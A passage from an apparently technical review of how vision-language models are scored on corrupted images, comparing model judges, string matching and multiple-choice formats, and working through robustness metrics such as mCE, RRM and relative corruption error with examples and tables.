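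The judge had less of an advantage over string matching when models gave more wrong answers. Two versions of BLIP, an older model fine-tuned on question answering, averaged a human score of 0.53, compared with 0.76 for the two newer models. In three of the four tests of BLIP, string matching agreed with people slightly better than LAVE with GPT-3.5 did. Mañas and colleagues explain that string matching identifies wrong answers well, while a language model accepts some of them. For example, GPT-3.5 accepted "sink" as the answer to "What is this kind of sink called?"

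This is a concern for corruption tests, since corruption makes models give more wrong answers. The comparison is confounded, though, because fine-tuning had also taught BLIP to give short, benchmark-style answers, which may have helped string matching.

Human raters also disagreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Mañas and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to ambiguous questions and answers. No judge could perfectly match ratings this noisy.

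Libovický and colleagues provide more direct evidence on how often judges accept wrong answers. They wrote questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, some of which ask about a photograph, for example the name of the singer or cave it shows. Two people marked each answer to the development questions (1,408 text questions and 548 about images), and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta.

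For text questions, an average of 33 in every 100 answers were correct according to people, and the judge accepted 29 of them, or 88%. It also accepted 5 of the 66 wrong answers, or about 8%. But this second rate varied a lot with the language:

| Questions about | Wrong answers accepted, local language | Wrong answers accepted, English |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 3% | 12% |
| Slovakia | 3% | 10% |
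| Ukraine | 5% | 14% |

These figures are approximate because they come from rounded counts, and they include some answers that one of the two people had accepted. Still, the same judge accepted wrong answers about three times as often in English as in the local language. For questions about images, the rate was only about 1% to 5%. The rate can therefore vary widely between settings, and a judge that accepts few wrong answers about clean images might accept many more about corrupted ones.

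The judge's verdicts on individual answers had a correlation of 0.79 with human verdicts for text questions and 0.81 for image questions, compared with 0.59 and 0.41 for chrF, which measures overlapping character sequences. When Libovický and colleagues used the judge to rank models, the correlation with human rankings was 0.95 for text and 1.00 for images. The image result is weaker evidence than it seems because each ranking covered only five models. It also concerns accuracy, not the drop in accuracy when images are corrupted, which a judge can get wrong if its errors change with corruption.

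A newer judge did better on a different task. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that find the relevant part of a video lasting at least an hour and then answer a question about it. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared each answer with a reference, and human annotators upheld 99.0% of its decisions.

This limits how often the judge could have been wrong. About 35% of the best system's answers passed. If the decisions that people checked had a similar mix, the judge accepted at most about 1.5% of wrong answers and at least 97% of correct ones. However, annotators may find it easier to uphold a decision than to mark an answer independently, particularly if they saw the judge's verdict first. The videos were also not deliberately corrupted.

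LogiScope-VQA is closer to a corruption test because many of its images come from warehouse surveillance cameras, and Zhou and colleagues describe these images as often wide-angle, low-resolution and cluttered. They don't report in the main text how often the judge agreed with people.

### Why GPT-4o outscored people on short answers

GPT-4o scored higher than people on R-Bench's short answers (0.712 to 0.678), which Li and colleagues attribute to the questions being open-ended. This result shows the limits of scoring with a single reference answer. If a question asks what a man is doing and the reference answer is "waiting for a bus", the answer "looking at his phone" may also be right, but a judge that has only the reference answer is likely to mark it wrong.

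Mañas and colleagues examined 400 answers that people had accepted but string matching had given little or no credit. In 34% of them, the question had several correct answers, and in 21% the answer was a synonym of a reference answer. From the text alone, a judge can recognise a synonym but often can't tell whether a different answer is also true of the image.

Extra reference answers help with this problem. For one model, BLIP-2, LAVE's correlation with human ratings was 0.74 on questions with ten reference answers and 0.60 on questions with one. The correlation for string matching fell further, from 0.72 to 0.41. The two sets contain different questions, so the number of references may not explain the whole difference. But the results suggest that a judge only partly makes up for missing references.

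Li and colleagues' explanation also conflicts with another of their assumptions. They didn't compare people's answers on clean images with those on corrupted images, because they assumed that the answers on clean images would almost match the references. But if people lose points because the questions are open, they should lose them on clean images too. Scoring people's answers on the clean images would show how high a careful viewer can score when each question has only one reference answer. If that score is about 0.7, corruption barely lowered people's scores, and GPT-4o's 0.712 is near the practical maximum.

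GPT-4o's lead of 0.034 over the human average is also small, and that average is based on only three of the five people. The judge was itself a GPT model and may have favoured answers worded like its own. R-Bench's results therefore don't show that GPT-4o understands corrupted images better than people do, even for short answers.

### Testing a judge on clean and corrupted images

No published study appears to have measured a judge's errors separately on answers to clean and corrupted images. Li and colleagues report no comparison between R-Bench's judge and human marks at all. The test would be fairly simple. A tester would collect a model's answers to the same questions about clean and corrupted images, shuffle them, and have two people mark each answer using the clean image and the reference. The markers shouldn't know which version of the image the model saw or what the judge decided.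 The tester would then calculate a and f separately for the clean and corrupted images, ideally at each severity.

The number of wrong answers in the sample matters most for measuring f. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in f from 5% to 15% at the 5% significance level, the tester needs about 140 wrong answers on clean images and 140 on corrupted ones. For a model that is right on 80% of clean images and 60% of corrupted ones, this means marking about 700 answers on clean images and 350 on corrupted ones. Refusals such as "the image is too blurry to tell" need their own category, because the markers and the judge might treat them differently.

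Once the tester knows a and f, they can estimate the true accuracy:

c = (measured accuracy − f) / (a − f)

In the earlier example, the judge marked 63% of answers on corrupted images correct, with a = 95% and f = 15%. The formula gives (0.63 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 60%, which is the true accuracy. If the tester had wrongly estimated f as 10%, the result would be 62.4%. Using the clean-image value of 5% would give 64.4%, so the estimated drop would be less than 16 points instead of the true 20.

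The tester should also check the judge on answers from more than one model. A model that names a specific object when unsure will make different mistakes from one that gives vague answers, and the judge may accept those mistakes at different rates. If two models' scores drop by amounts that differ by only a few points, the tester needs human marks for both before deciding which is more robust.

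## Turning open questions into multiple choice

String matching and model judges both have to interpret the tested model's free text. Multiple choice avoids most of that work. The tester lists a few possible answers, one of them correct, and the model picks one by its letter. A program then checks whether the letter is the right one, which is almost as simple as scoring a classifier.

To convert an open question, the tester keeps the question and the reference answer, writes options meant to be wrong (called distractors), and checks that none of them is right. Since models may favour certain positions, the tester should vary the order of the options. Finally, a program has to find the chosen letter in the model's reply. Each of these steps can change the measured drop in accuracy.

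### Writing and checking distractors

The distractors determine how much of the image a model needs to see. For "What is parked at the kerb?", the options could be "bus, sandwich, piano, cloud" or "bus, truck, tram, van". A model can answer from the first list without the photograph, so almost any model would look robust. With the second, it has to tell a bus from similar vehicles, which gets hard once blur hides the windows. But distractors can also be so close to the answer that they are correct too, as "vehicle" is for a bus and "coach" might be.

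Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, automated this work with a program called AutoConverter. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who built MMCBench.) AutoConverter takes an image, a question and its reference answer, and adds three distractors. GPT-4o does every step, with a different prompt each time:

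1. Five "proposers" suggest distractors, each based on one kind of mistake: misunderstanding a concept, misreading the image, faulty reasoning, mishandling data, or question bias.
2. A "reviewer" comments on how plausible each distractor is. The proposers revise their suggestions and remove any that are too close to the correct answer.
3. A "selector" picks the three hardest.
4. A "checker" rates from 1 to 5 how confident it is that only one option is right. If the rating is below 4, a "refiner" rewrites the distractors, for up to three rounds.

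For example, one question shows a food web and asks which species is directly affected if all the rabbits die. The answer is "lion". The distractors are "owl", which is not directly affected; "snake", which a model might pick after following the wrong arrow; and "deer", which looks a bit like a rabbit in the diagram.

Zhang and colleagues tested the program on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions that already had human-written distractors. The table shows the average accuracy of four small models on the same images and questions with different distractors.

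| Distractors | Average accuracy | Checker's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 41.8% | 4.59 |
| Written by GPT-4o from one simple prompt | 46.0% | 4.59 |
| AutoConverter | 40.7% | 4.69 |
| AutoConverter without the rewriting step | 37.8% | 4.28 |

Accuracy differed by more than 5 points between the simple prompt and the full program, even though only the distractors changed. The last row has the lowest accuracy, probably in part because more of its questions had a second correct option. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the distractors are good.

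The team then used AutoConverter to build VMCBench from 20 existing datasets, 12 with open questions and 8 that were already multiple choice. Six PhD students checked 2,400 of the 9,450 converted questions, including every question with a rating below 5. They judged 95% of the questions rated 5 to be correct, 84% of those rated 4, 63% of those rated 3, and 51% of those rated 1 or 2. They traced 59% of the errors to wrong reference answers in the original datasets.

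Zhang and colleagues removed the faulty questions the students found, which left 9,018. But the students had checked only 1,101 of the 8,151 questions rated 5. If 5% of the unchecked ones are faulty, about 350 bad questions remain, or 4% of the benchmark. A question with a wrong reference answer often produces a wrong-wrong pair, so a few such questions slightly reduce the measured drop.

AutoConverter writes its distractors for the clean image, so a corruption test would also need to check whether they can still be ruled out from the corrupted one. If blur reduces a bus to a large dark box, "truck" may fit the image as well as "bus" does, even though only "bus" matches the reference answer.

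### How badly string matching ranked the models

Zhang and colleagues turned to multiple choice because string matching ranked models poorly. They gave 12 models questions from VQAv2, the second version of the VQA dataset, and asked for short words or phrases if possible. The official scoring script put GPT-4o's accuracy at 32%, but this rose to 88% after people re-marked the answers that had not received full credit. The script gave 0 to "On his chin." because the reference was "chin", and to "Streetlights" because the reference was "street lights".

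They also say that about 66% of GPT-4o's apparent errors were scoring failures. This doesn't fit easily with the other two figures, because correcting 66% of a 68-point shortfall would raise accuracy to about 77%. Either way, the script missed most of GPT-4o's correct answers.

They then built a GPT-4o judge, whose verdicts on VQAv2 had 0.95 agreement with people's, and used its ranking of the models' open answers as the standard. The table shows the Spearman correlation with this ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

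| Dataset | String matching on open answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| OKVQA (questions that need outside knowledge) | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people) | 0.00 | 0.97 |

With only 12 models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, but the pattern is the same on all three datasets. The low correlation doesn't contradict the 0.60 that Mañas and colleagues found for the VQA rule, because they compared scores for individual answers. Zhang and colleagues compared whole models, and some models lose far more than others by answering in sentences.

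The standard has a weakness too, because GPT-4o both judged the open answers and wrote the distractors. To test for bias, Zhang and colleagues also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro write distractors. The resulting model rankings had an average correlation of 0.90, so the choice of distractor-writing model made little difference.

They also avoided judges because scores can change with the judge's version. On MM-Vet, a benchmark with longer answers, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave the same answers scores 6% higher than a May 2024 version, although both ranked the 12 models identically. A tester who takes scores for clean images from an old leaderboard and uses a newer judge to score answers about corrupted images could therefore miss part of the drop.

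All of these comparisons used uncorrupted images. They support using multiple choice to rank models by accuracy, but a ranking by how much accuracy models lose on corrupted images could still differ between formats.

### How guessing shrinks the drop

A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question can still get it right by guessing. Let c be the share of questions it can answer from the image, and g its chance of picking the right option on the others. Then:

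measured accuracy = c + g × (1 − c)

Multiple-choice accuracy follows the scoring-error formula from the previous sections, with every known answer accepted and g as the share of unknown answers marked right. If the model guesses at random among four options, g is 25%. If c, the share of answers it knows, falls from 80% on clean images to 60% on corrupted ones, measured accuracy falls from 85% to 70%, a drop of 15 points instead of 20. For any fixed g, the measured drop is (1 − g) times the true drop.

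But g can also change with corruption. Suppose the options are "bus, truck, bicycle, bench". A model that sees only a large box can rule out the bicycle and the bench, so it has a 50% chance of being right. On clean images, it may have no such clue for the questions it fails. The model may also do worse than chance, for example if a blurred bus looks like a truck and "truck" is an option. The table shows several cases, all with a true fall from 80% to 60%.

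| Case | g, clean | g, corrupted | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Measured drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open answers, scored perfectly | 0% | 0% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Ten options, pure guessing | 10% | 10% | 82% | 64% | 18 points |
| Four options, pure guessing | 25% | 25% | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| Four options, two always ruled out | 50% | 50% | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Two of four ruled out only on corrupted images | 25% | 50% | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
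| Misleading distractor on corrupted images | 25% | 5% | 85% | 62% | 23 points |

If g is known, a tester can undo the effect with the same correction as for a judge, c = (measured accuracy − g) / (1 − g). Chance-corrected ratios use the same idea. With g at 25%, the 70% in the third row becomes 60% again. But if the model has ruled out two options, using 25% would turn a measured 80% into 73%, and the corrected drop would be 7 points instead of 20.

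Most multiple-choice questions also have no "cannot tell" option. A model that would have answered that the photograph was too blurry has to pick a letter instead, and with four options it will be right about a quarter of the time. If this happens on 20 of every 100 questions, the format adds about 5 correct answers. Testers could add a "cannot tell" option, but they would then have to decide how severe the corruption must be for that option to be correct.

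### Options as clues

The list of options also gives a model hints about what to look for. Someone who sees "a long dark object" in a blurry photograph may not think of an umbrella, but can recognise one after reading "umbrella, cane, fishing rod, rifle". An open question therefore requires a model to produce an answer that multiple choice only requires it to recognise. This could make a large difference on corrupted images, because a few surviving details may be enough to choose between four named objects but not to name one unprompted.

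A model can also guess from the options without using the image. If a question asks what a man in the rain is holding, "umbrella" is a good guess whatever the photograph shows. Corruption can't reduce the accuracy that comes from such guesses, so the measured drop is smaller. Testers can estimate this accuracy by testing the model without the image. Open questions have the same problem, but a list of options adds clues, such as one option that is much longer or more specific than the others.

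### Rotating the options

Some models pick certain positions, such as the first option, more often than others. This bias matters most when the model is unsure. Suppose a model can answer 80% of questions on clean images and 60% on corrupted ones, and picks A on the rest. If A is correct for 40% of the questions it can't answer, the measured drop is 12 points. If A is correct for only 10%, the drop is 18 points, even though the model can answer the same share of questions in both cases.

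Circular evaluation addresses a model's preference for certain option positions by asking each question several times and moving every option one place along each time. With four options, the correct answer appears once in each position. If the tester averages over all four copies, a model that always picks A scores 25%. MMBench's own procedure is stricter, and counts a question as correct only if the model gets every copy right. The same model then scores 0, and a model that picks at random each time passes about one question in 256. But a model that always guesses "umbrella" still passes every question where that is the correct answer.

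Rotation also requires more answers. Saxena and colleagues collected about 189,000 per model, and fully rotating all their questions would have required up to about 1.2 million.

When Zhang and colleagues reshuffled the answer options in VMCBench twice, the accuracy of six models changed by at most 0.7 points. This suggests that option position had little effect on average, at least with clean images. Position may matter more with corrupted images, because a model's position preferences have more effect when it knows fewer of the answers.

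### Extracting the letter

Even when the prompt asks for only a letter, a model may reply "B.", "(B)", "The answer is B" or "A bus". A strict scoring program accepts only "B", while a looser one that searches for a capital letter might read "A bus" as option A. R-Bench has a language model match such replies to the options, which brings back some of the problems of using a model as a judge.

As with exact match, rejected replies inflate the drop in accuracy if they become more common on corrupted images. Suppose a model picks the right option on 85% of clean images and 70% of corrupted ones, but the program finds no letter in 2% of the replies for clean images and 12% of those for corrupted ones. If the program counts these replies as wrong, and the model picked the right option as often in them as in the others, measured accuracy falls from 83.3% to 61.6%, a drop of 21.7 points instead of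 15.

A tester can detect this by reporting coverage (the share of replies that contain a valid letter) separately for clean and corrupted images.

### Forty-eight ways to print the same options

Even the punctuation around the options can change a model's score. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, varied three parts of the prompt that don't affect its meaning:

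- the option labels: A/B/C/D, a/b/c/d, 1/2/3/4 or I/II/III/IV;
- the mark next to each label: a dot, a colon, one bracket or two brackets;
- the separator between options: a line break, a comma or a semicolon.

The researchers tested the 48 formats on seven open models, with language components of 3.8 to 7 billion parameters, and five datasets: A-OKVQA, MMBench, HRBench-4K, MME-RealWorld-Lite and V\*Bench. They rotated the options and turned off random sampling, so neither option order nor chance could explain the differences.

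On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OneVision scored 91.1% when the options were labeled with capital letters and dots and separated by line breaks. It scored 42.4% with the dataset's standard format, which uses lowercase letters enclosed in brackets and line breaks. Replacing those line breaks with commas lowered its score to 3.8%. Other models were more stable. Across all 48 formats, Qwen2.5-VL ranged from 85.1% to 88.2% and Gemma 3 from 77.1% to 78.7%. Model rankings changed often on A-OKVQA and MME-RealWorld-Lite. The top model stayed the same on MMBench and V\*Bench, and HRBench-4K had the most stable rankings overall.

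Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that failures to follow the instructions play only a minor role. This seems right for most formats but not for the largest falls in accuracy. They accept only the exact label, so "A." counts as wrong when the answer is "A". In the format where LLaVA-OneVision scored 42.4%, only 47.5% of its replies were valid labels. About 89% of those were correct, close to its score in the best format, so most of the lost accuracy came from replies that were not valid labels.

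Their results with PriDe also support this reading. PriDe corrects for a model's preference for certain labels, then takes the label with the highest corrected probability, so it always produces a valid label. In the same format, it raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 42.4% to 91.4%, Qwen2-VL's from 44.3% to 87.2%, and LLaVA-1.5's from 12.3% to 77.1%. Some of the gain may come from the correction itself, but the models could clearly identify the correct answer far more often than their scores under the strict rule showed.

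Invalid replies don't explain every difference. With Roman numerals, dots and line breaks, LLaVA-OneVision gave a valid label 99.4% of the time but scored only 59.9%, so it often chose the wrong option.

Rosenthal and colleagues trace part of the problem to tokenisation, the step that splits text into the units a model processes. Some models' tokenisers turn "(A" into one unit, so the label "A" never appears on its own. Accuracy was lower in such formats for LLaVA-1.5 (by 43 points), LLaVA-OneVision (31), Qwen2-VL (18) and Phi-3.5 (5), but not for Phi-4 or Qwen2.5-VL. Gemma 3's tokeniser always kept the label separate. Rosenthal and colleagues note that MMMU-Pro, one of the two question sets in VLM-RobustBench, uses the "(A)" format.

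Larger and newer models were also affected, but less. On V\*Bench, accuracy ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% for GPT-5.2-mini and from 41.8% to 47.7% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. These ranges of 4 to 6 points are smaller than the 8-point average loss that Saxena and colleagues measured for mild glass blur, but larger than many of the differences between models in how much accuracy they lose.

A corruption test uses the same format for clean and corrupted images, so some of the format's effect cancels when their scores are compared. But if the format causes the program to reject half of all replies on both, a 20-point drop appears as a 10-point drop. Two models with the same true drop could then look very different because one handles brackets badly. Rosenthal and colleagues used only clean images, so their study doesn't measure whether corruption makes models more sensitive to the format.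 One of their results suggests that it might. Most models chose each answer position about equally often on four of the datasets, but less evenly on MME-RealWorld-Lite, where even the best scores were below 50%.

### Agreement with open answers

Rosenthal and colleagues also removed the options, let the models answer freely, and had a language model judge the answers. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, where 1 means the same order. Agreement was highest on V\*Bench (0.67), followed by HRBench-4K (0.52), but was only 0.09 on A-OKVQA. They conclude that multiple choice is a poor substitute for open questions.

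These results conflict less with Zhang and colleagues' correlations of 0.71 to 0.97 than they seem to, because tau is usually lower than Spearman's correlation for the same rankings. For normally distributed data, tau values of 0.52 and 0.67 correspond to Spearman values of about 0.71 and 0.86, which are within that range. Only A-OKVQA clearly disagrees. If its multiple-choice ranking came from the standard format, the rejected replies could explain much of the gap. The seven models are also similar in size, while Zhang and colleagues' models probably differed more in ability, which makes a ranking easier to reproduce.

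The judge also adds uncertainty, because Rosenthal and colleagues did not validate it on every dataset and it came from the same model family as some of the tested models.

In another experiment, each model received its own open answer and then the multiple-choice question. Most models scored higher than in the open format, but the ranking of models still differed from the open-format ranking, and accuracy still depended on the prompt format. Multiple choice therefore seems to measure both vision and the separate skill of turning an answer into a letter.

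### BRUCE and corrupted scientific images

*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) uses multiple choice for chemistry and mathematics questions with corrupted images. Rehman and Shafique chose this format because open answers vary in wording, which makes it harder to measure how accuracy, confidence and errors change as an image gets worse. They used the same rule to extract the answer letter at every severity.

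They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on three question sets: ScienceQA chemistry, MathVista and MMJEE chemistry, which comes from a difficult Indian entrance exam. They blurred the images, reduced their contrast, rotated them or cropped them to the centre, at four strengths each. In a separate test, they removed more and more of each image, starting from one side.

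Their main score, the Robustness Corruption Index, averages four terms: the relative loss of accuracy, the change in how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, the loss of variety in its answers, and a weighted measure of answers that change from right to wrong. For models that don't report confidence, they average the other three. The variety term uses only the distribution of chosen answers, which is easy to calculate for letters but would be difficult for free text. It can reveal when a model falls back on one letter as images get worse.

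They found that high accuracy on clean images did not guarantee robustness. On ScienceQA chemistry, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 58.5% to 43.6%, averaged over the corruptions, while InternVL2.5-8B's fell only from 85.1% to 84.0%. But removing one side of the image hurt InternVL2.5-8B far more than the other corruptions. Its accuracy on MathVista was 71.9% on clean images, 69.4% on corrupted ones and 34.4% on side-cropped ones. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the same three sets was 60.2%, 58.2% and 59.7%.

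The results on MMJEE are much harder to interpret. Five of the seven models did better on corrupted images than on clean ones:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 21.7% | 23.2% |
| ChemVLM-8B | 15.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 13.0% | 17.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 10.9% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

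The clean percentages are consistent with a set of 46 questions, so one question is worth about 2 percentage points. Some questions have several correct options, all of which the model must select. With four options, guessing would succeed about 25% of the time on single-answer questions and 7% on the others. Every clean score is below 25%, so most of these models may have been doing little better than guessing. With accuracy this low, a drop on corrupted images is weak evidence about robustness.

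Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on the clean images but 13.6% when parts of the images were missing, which is especially strange. Rehman and Shafique repeated the run, got the same result and ruled out an implementation error. But they used the same prompt and extraction rule, so an extraction problem would have appeared again. Publishing coverage for each condition would help settle this. They also give this model an index of 0.298, although the formula for relative accuracy loss divides by clean accuracy, which is 0 here.

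LLaVA-NeXT scored exactly the same on clean and corrupted images in the other two question sets, with 39.4% on ScienceQA and 32.4% on MathVista. It may have chosen much the same letters whatever the image showed, or there may have been a fault in the run. If it did ignore the images, its accuracy drop of zero would make it look perfectly robust.

In some scientific questions, the answer options are printed in the image, so cropping can remove their labels. Of the roughly 26,000 side-cropping failures that Rehman and Shafique sorted into types, 3,400 involved lost or hidden option labels. In those cases, a model may have worked out the answer but had no way to match it to a letter. A tester can avoid this by supplying the options as text and corrupting only the picture.

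### When to use multiple choice

Scoring multiple choice takes as little compute as string matching and is just as repeatable. It avoids the changes between judge versions that Zhang and colleagues found, and it keeps wordier answers from being marked wrong as long as the model still gives a letter. Guessing adds a little randomness. If a model guesses on 400 of 1,000 questions with four options each, guessing alone gives its accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points.

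A multiple-choice test no longer matches how people use these models. Someone who photographs a street sign in the rain asks what it says without supplying four possible readings. A model might choose the right street from a list but name the wrong one when asked openly. As images get worse, its open answers might also become less accurate while the options keep its multiple-choice accuracy high. Multiple choice is therefore better suited to comparing corruptions for one model than to estimating how often users will get a wrong answer. R-Bench shows that the ranking of models can depend on the answer format.

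None of these three studies asked the same questions in both formats on both clean and corrupted images. A tester could do this with a few hundred open questions and their multiple-choice versions. The open answers would need a judge whose errors people had checked on corrupted images. The multiple-choice version would need rotated options, a coverage figure for each severity and a run without images. If the difference between the two formats' drops in accuracy were about what guessing predicts, multiple choice would be a simpler substitute for open questions. A larger difference would mean that the options were helping or misleading the model in ways that depend on the corruption.

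## Accuracy on corrupted images, drops and ratios

Scoring every answer gives each model a clean accuracy and a corrupted accuracy. Benchmarks combine these two numbers in several ways, and the choice can change which model looks more robust. Two hypothetical models, A and B, illustrate this. A answers 90% of questions correctly on clean images and 72% on corrupted ones, while B answers 60% and 56% correctly.

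### Corrupted accuracy, drop and ratio

Accuracy on corrupted images, which R-Bench calls absolute robustness, matters most to someone choosing a model for a camera that is often out of focus. But it mixes robustness with general ability. A does better than B here because it was already far more accurate on clean images.

Accuracy drops by 18 points for A and 4 for B. The drop is the relevant measure for deciding whether a better camera is worth the money, because with perfect images A would answer 18 more questions correctly per 100 and B only 4 more.

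The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy is 0.80 for A and 0.93 for B. The ratio measures the loss relative to clean accuracy, since a model with few correct answers has few to lose. A model that falls from 45% to 36% also has a ratio of 0.80, although its 9-point drop is half of A's.

The ratio also counts questions that the model got wrong on the clean image but right on the corrupted one, so it is not the share of correct answers that survive the corruption. A kept 70 of its 90 correct answers (78%) and B kept 52 of 60 (87%). R-Bench's "relative robustness" differs from both measures because it compares a model's two answers with each other, not its two accuracies.

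### Corruption error against a reference model

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average over corruptions depends heavily on the hard ones. To adjust for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on ImageNet-C by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each type of corruption, they add up the error rates E at the five severities s:

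CE = (sum of E_s for the model) / (sum of E_s for the reference)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruption types. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that "any baseline will do", even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, mCE would be a plain average of error rates.

Dividing by AlexNet's error gives some corruptions more weight than others. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists that error for each corruption, ranging from 56% for brightness changes to 92% for impulse noise. One extra point of error therefore adds 1.8 points to a model's CE for brightness but only 1.1 for impulse noise.

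Suppose the reference for A and B is a model whose accuracy falls from 50% on clean images to 30% on corrupted ones. On corrupted images, A is wrong 28% of the time, B 44% and the reference 70%. A's corruption error is 28/70 = 40%, and B's is 44/70 = 63%. Lower is better, so A does better than B. For a single corruption, corruption error always ranks models in the same order as corrupted accuracy, because every model's error rate is divided by the same number.

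The relative version subtracts the clean error at each severity, for both models:

Relative CE = (sum of E_s − E_clean for the model) / (sum of E_s − E_clean for the reference)

The reference lost 20 points, A lost 18 and B lost 4, so A scores 18/20 = 90% and B scores 4/20 = 20%. Lower is better, so B has the better score. With B as the reference, A would score 18/4 = 450%.

In Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, ResNet-50 is more accurate than the older AlexNet on corrupted images but loses slightly more accuracy relative to clean images. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, compared with 100% for AlexNet by definition. Its clean error is also much lower (23.9%, compared with 43.5%). Combining the published figures gives an average error on corrupted images of about 61% for ResNet-50 and 79% for AlexNet, so ResNet-50 lost about 37 points of accuracy and AlexNet about 35.

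Saxena and colleagues also calculate mCE for VLM-RobustBench, using the model with the lowest clean accuracy as the reference, which is Gemma-3-12B on MMBench. The table compares some of their mCE values with each model's error on clean images divided by the reference model's error on clean images.

| Model | Clean error as a share of Gemma's | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 63% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 79% | 77.5% |
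| InternVL3.5-8B | 74% | 81.2% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 91% | 92.0% |

For the eight models other than Gemma, the two columns differ by about 7 points at most, and for five of them by less than 2. Saxena and colleagues call Qwen3-VL-30B the most robust model on MMBench because of its mCE of 62.9%, but it would have gotten about 63% with no corruption at all. Most of their 133 settings barely change accuracy on MMBench, so mCE there largely measures clean accuracy.

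### Subtracting the accuracy from guessing

To remove the effect of guessing on multiple-choice scores, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChEF*, a framework for evaluating multimodal models, subtract the accuracy of random guessing from both clean and corrupted accuracy. They call the result Relative Robustness for Multi-Choice (RRM):

RRM = (acc_crp − acc_rand) / (acc − acc_rand)

Here acc is clean accuracy, acc_crp is corrupted accuracy and acc_rand is the accuracy of random guessing.

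In the earlier example with four options, measured accuracy fell from 85% to 70%, while the share of questions the model could answer without guessing fell from 80% to 60%. The ratio of the measured accuracies is 0.82, but RRM is (70 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 0.75, which equals the true ratio, 60/80. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing leaves three quarters of the share answered without guessing, and the three quarters cancels in the ratio.

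Like the chance-corrected drop, RRM is wrong if guesses become more or less accurate on corrupted images. RRM would be 0.92 if the model could rule out two of the four options on those images.

Shi and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 on ScienceQA and MMBench, where guessing gives 35.80% and 27.57%. On MMBench, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 44.13% to 35.85%. It kept 81% of its accuracy, but its RRM, the share of its margin over guessing that it kept, was only 50%.

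The published RRM values probably reflect changes to the question's wording more than corruption of the image. Shi and colleagues applied a sequence of noise, blur, weather and digital effects to each image, then cropped, resized and rotated it. They also altered the question with typos, synonyms or reordered options. They report that the image changes had a relatively minor effect and the text changes a significant one.

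InstructBLIP's RRM on MMBench also looks like a misprint. Its accuracy fell from 65.73% to 56.04%, which gives an RRM of 74.6%, but the paper lists 52.50%, the same number as for LLaMA-Adapter-v2. InstructBLIP's published average over both question sets, 72.85%, is consistent only with 74.6%.

### Dividing the drop by visual gain

The nine models in VLM-RobustBench's main comparison did better than random guessing even with the image removed. They averaged about 41% on MMBench and about 24% on MMMU-Pro, where guessing among ten options gives 10%.

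Saxena and colleagues therefore measure how much the image helps each model, and divide the drop by that amount:

visual gain = clean accuracy − no-image accuracy

Relative Corruption Error (RCE) = drop / visual gain × 100%

An RCE of 0% means that corruption did not lower the model's accuracy. At 100%, the model is as accurate with the corrupted image as with no image, and above 100% it is less accurate.

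Suppose A is right 40% of the time without images and B 50% of the time. A's visual gain is 50 points, so its RCE is 18/50 = 36%. B's is 10 points, so its RCE is 4/10 = 40%. B's accuracy fell by far less than A's, but B is slightly less robust by this measure because images had added little to its accuracy.

If no-image accuracy replaces the guessing rate in RRM, 1 − RRM equals RCE. The table shows how A and B score on all the metrics so far.

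| Metric | Model A | Model B | Looks more robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted accuracy | 72% | 56% | A |
| Accuracy drop | 18 points | 4 points | B |
| Ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy | 0.80 | 0.93 | B |
| Corruption error (reference falls from 50% to 30%) | 40% | 63% | A |
| Relative corruption error (same reference) | 90% | 20% | B |
| RRM, if the questions have four options | 0.72 | 0.89 | B |
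| RCE of VLM-RobustBench | 36% | 40% | A |

A's lead in the last row depends on a single answer. B's visual gain is 10 points, measured on 100 questions, so losing 3 points instead of 4 would lower its RCE to 30% and put it ahead of A.

### Floors and ceilings

A model that barely beats guessing can't lose much accuracy, so it tends to look robust. Qiu, Kan and colleagues tested 11 models with 40 types of corruption in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions* (2025). The table shows results for three of the models on the smaller version of the benchmark, which has 50 questions per capability. The last column assumes that guessing gives 25% accuracy.

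| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Drop | Ratio | Ratio after subtracting guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 73.2% | 6.5 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Otter | 44.9% | 41.6% | 3.3 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
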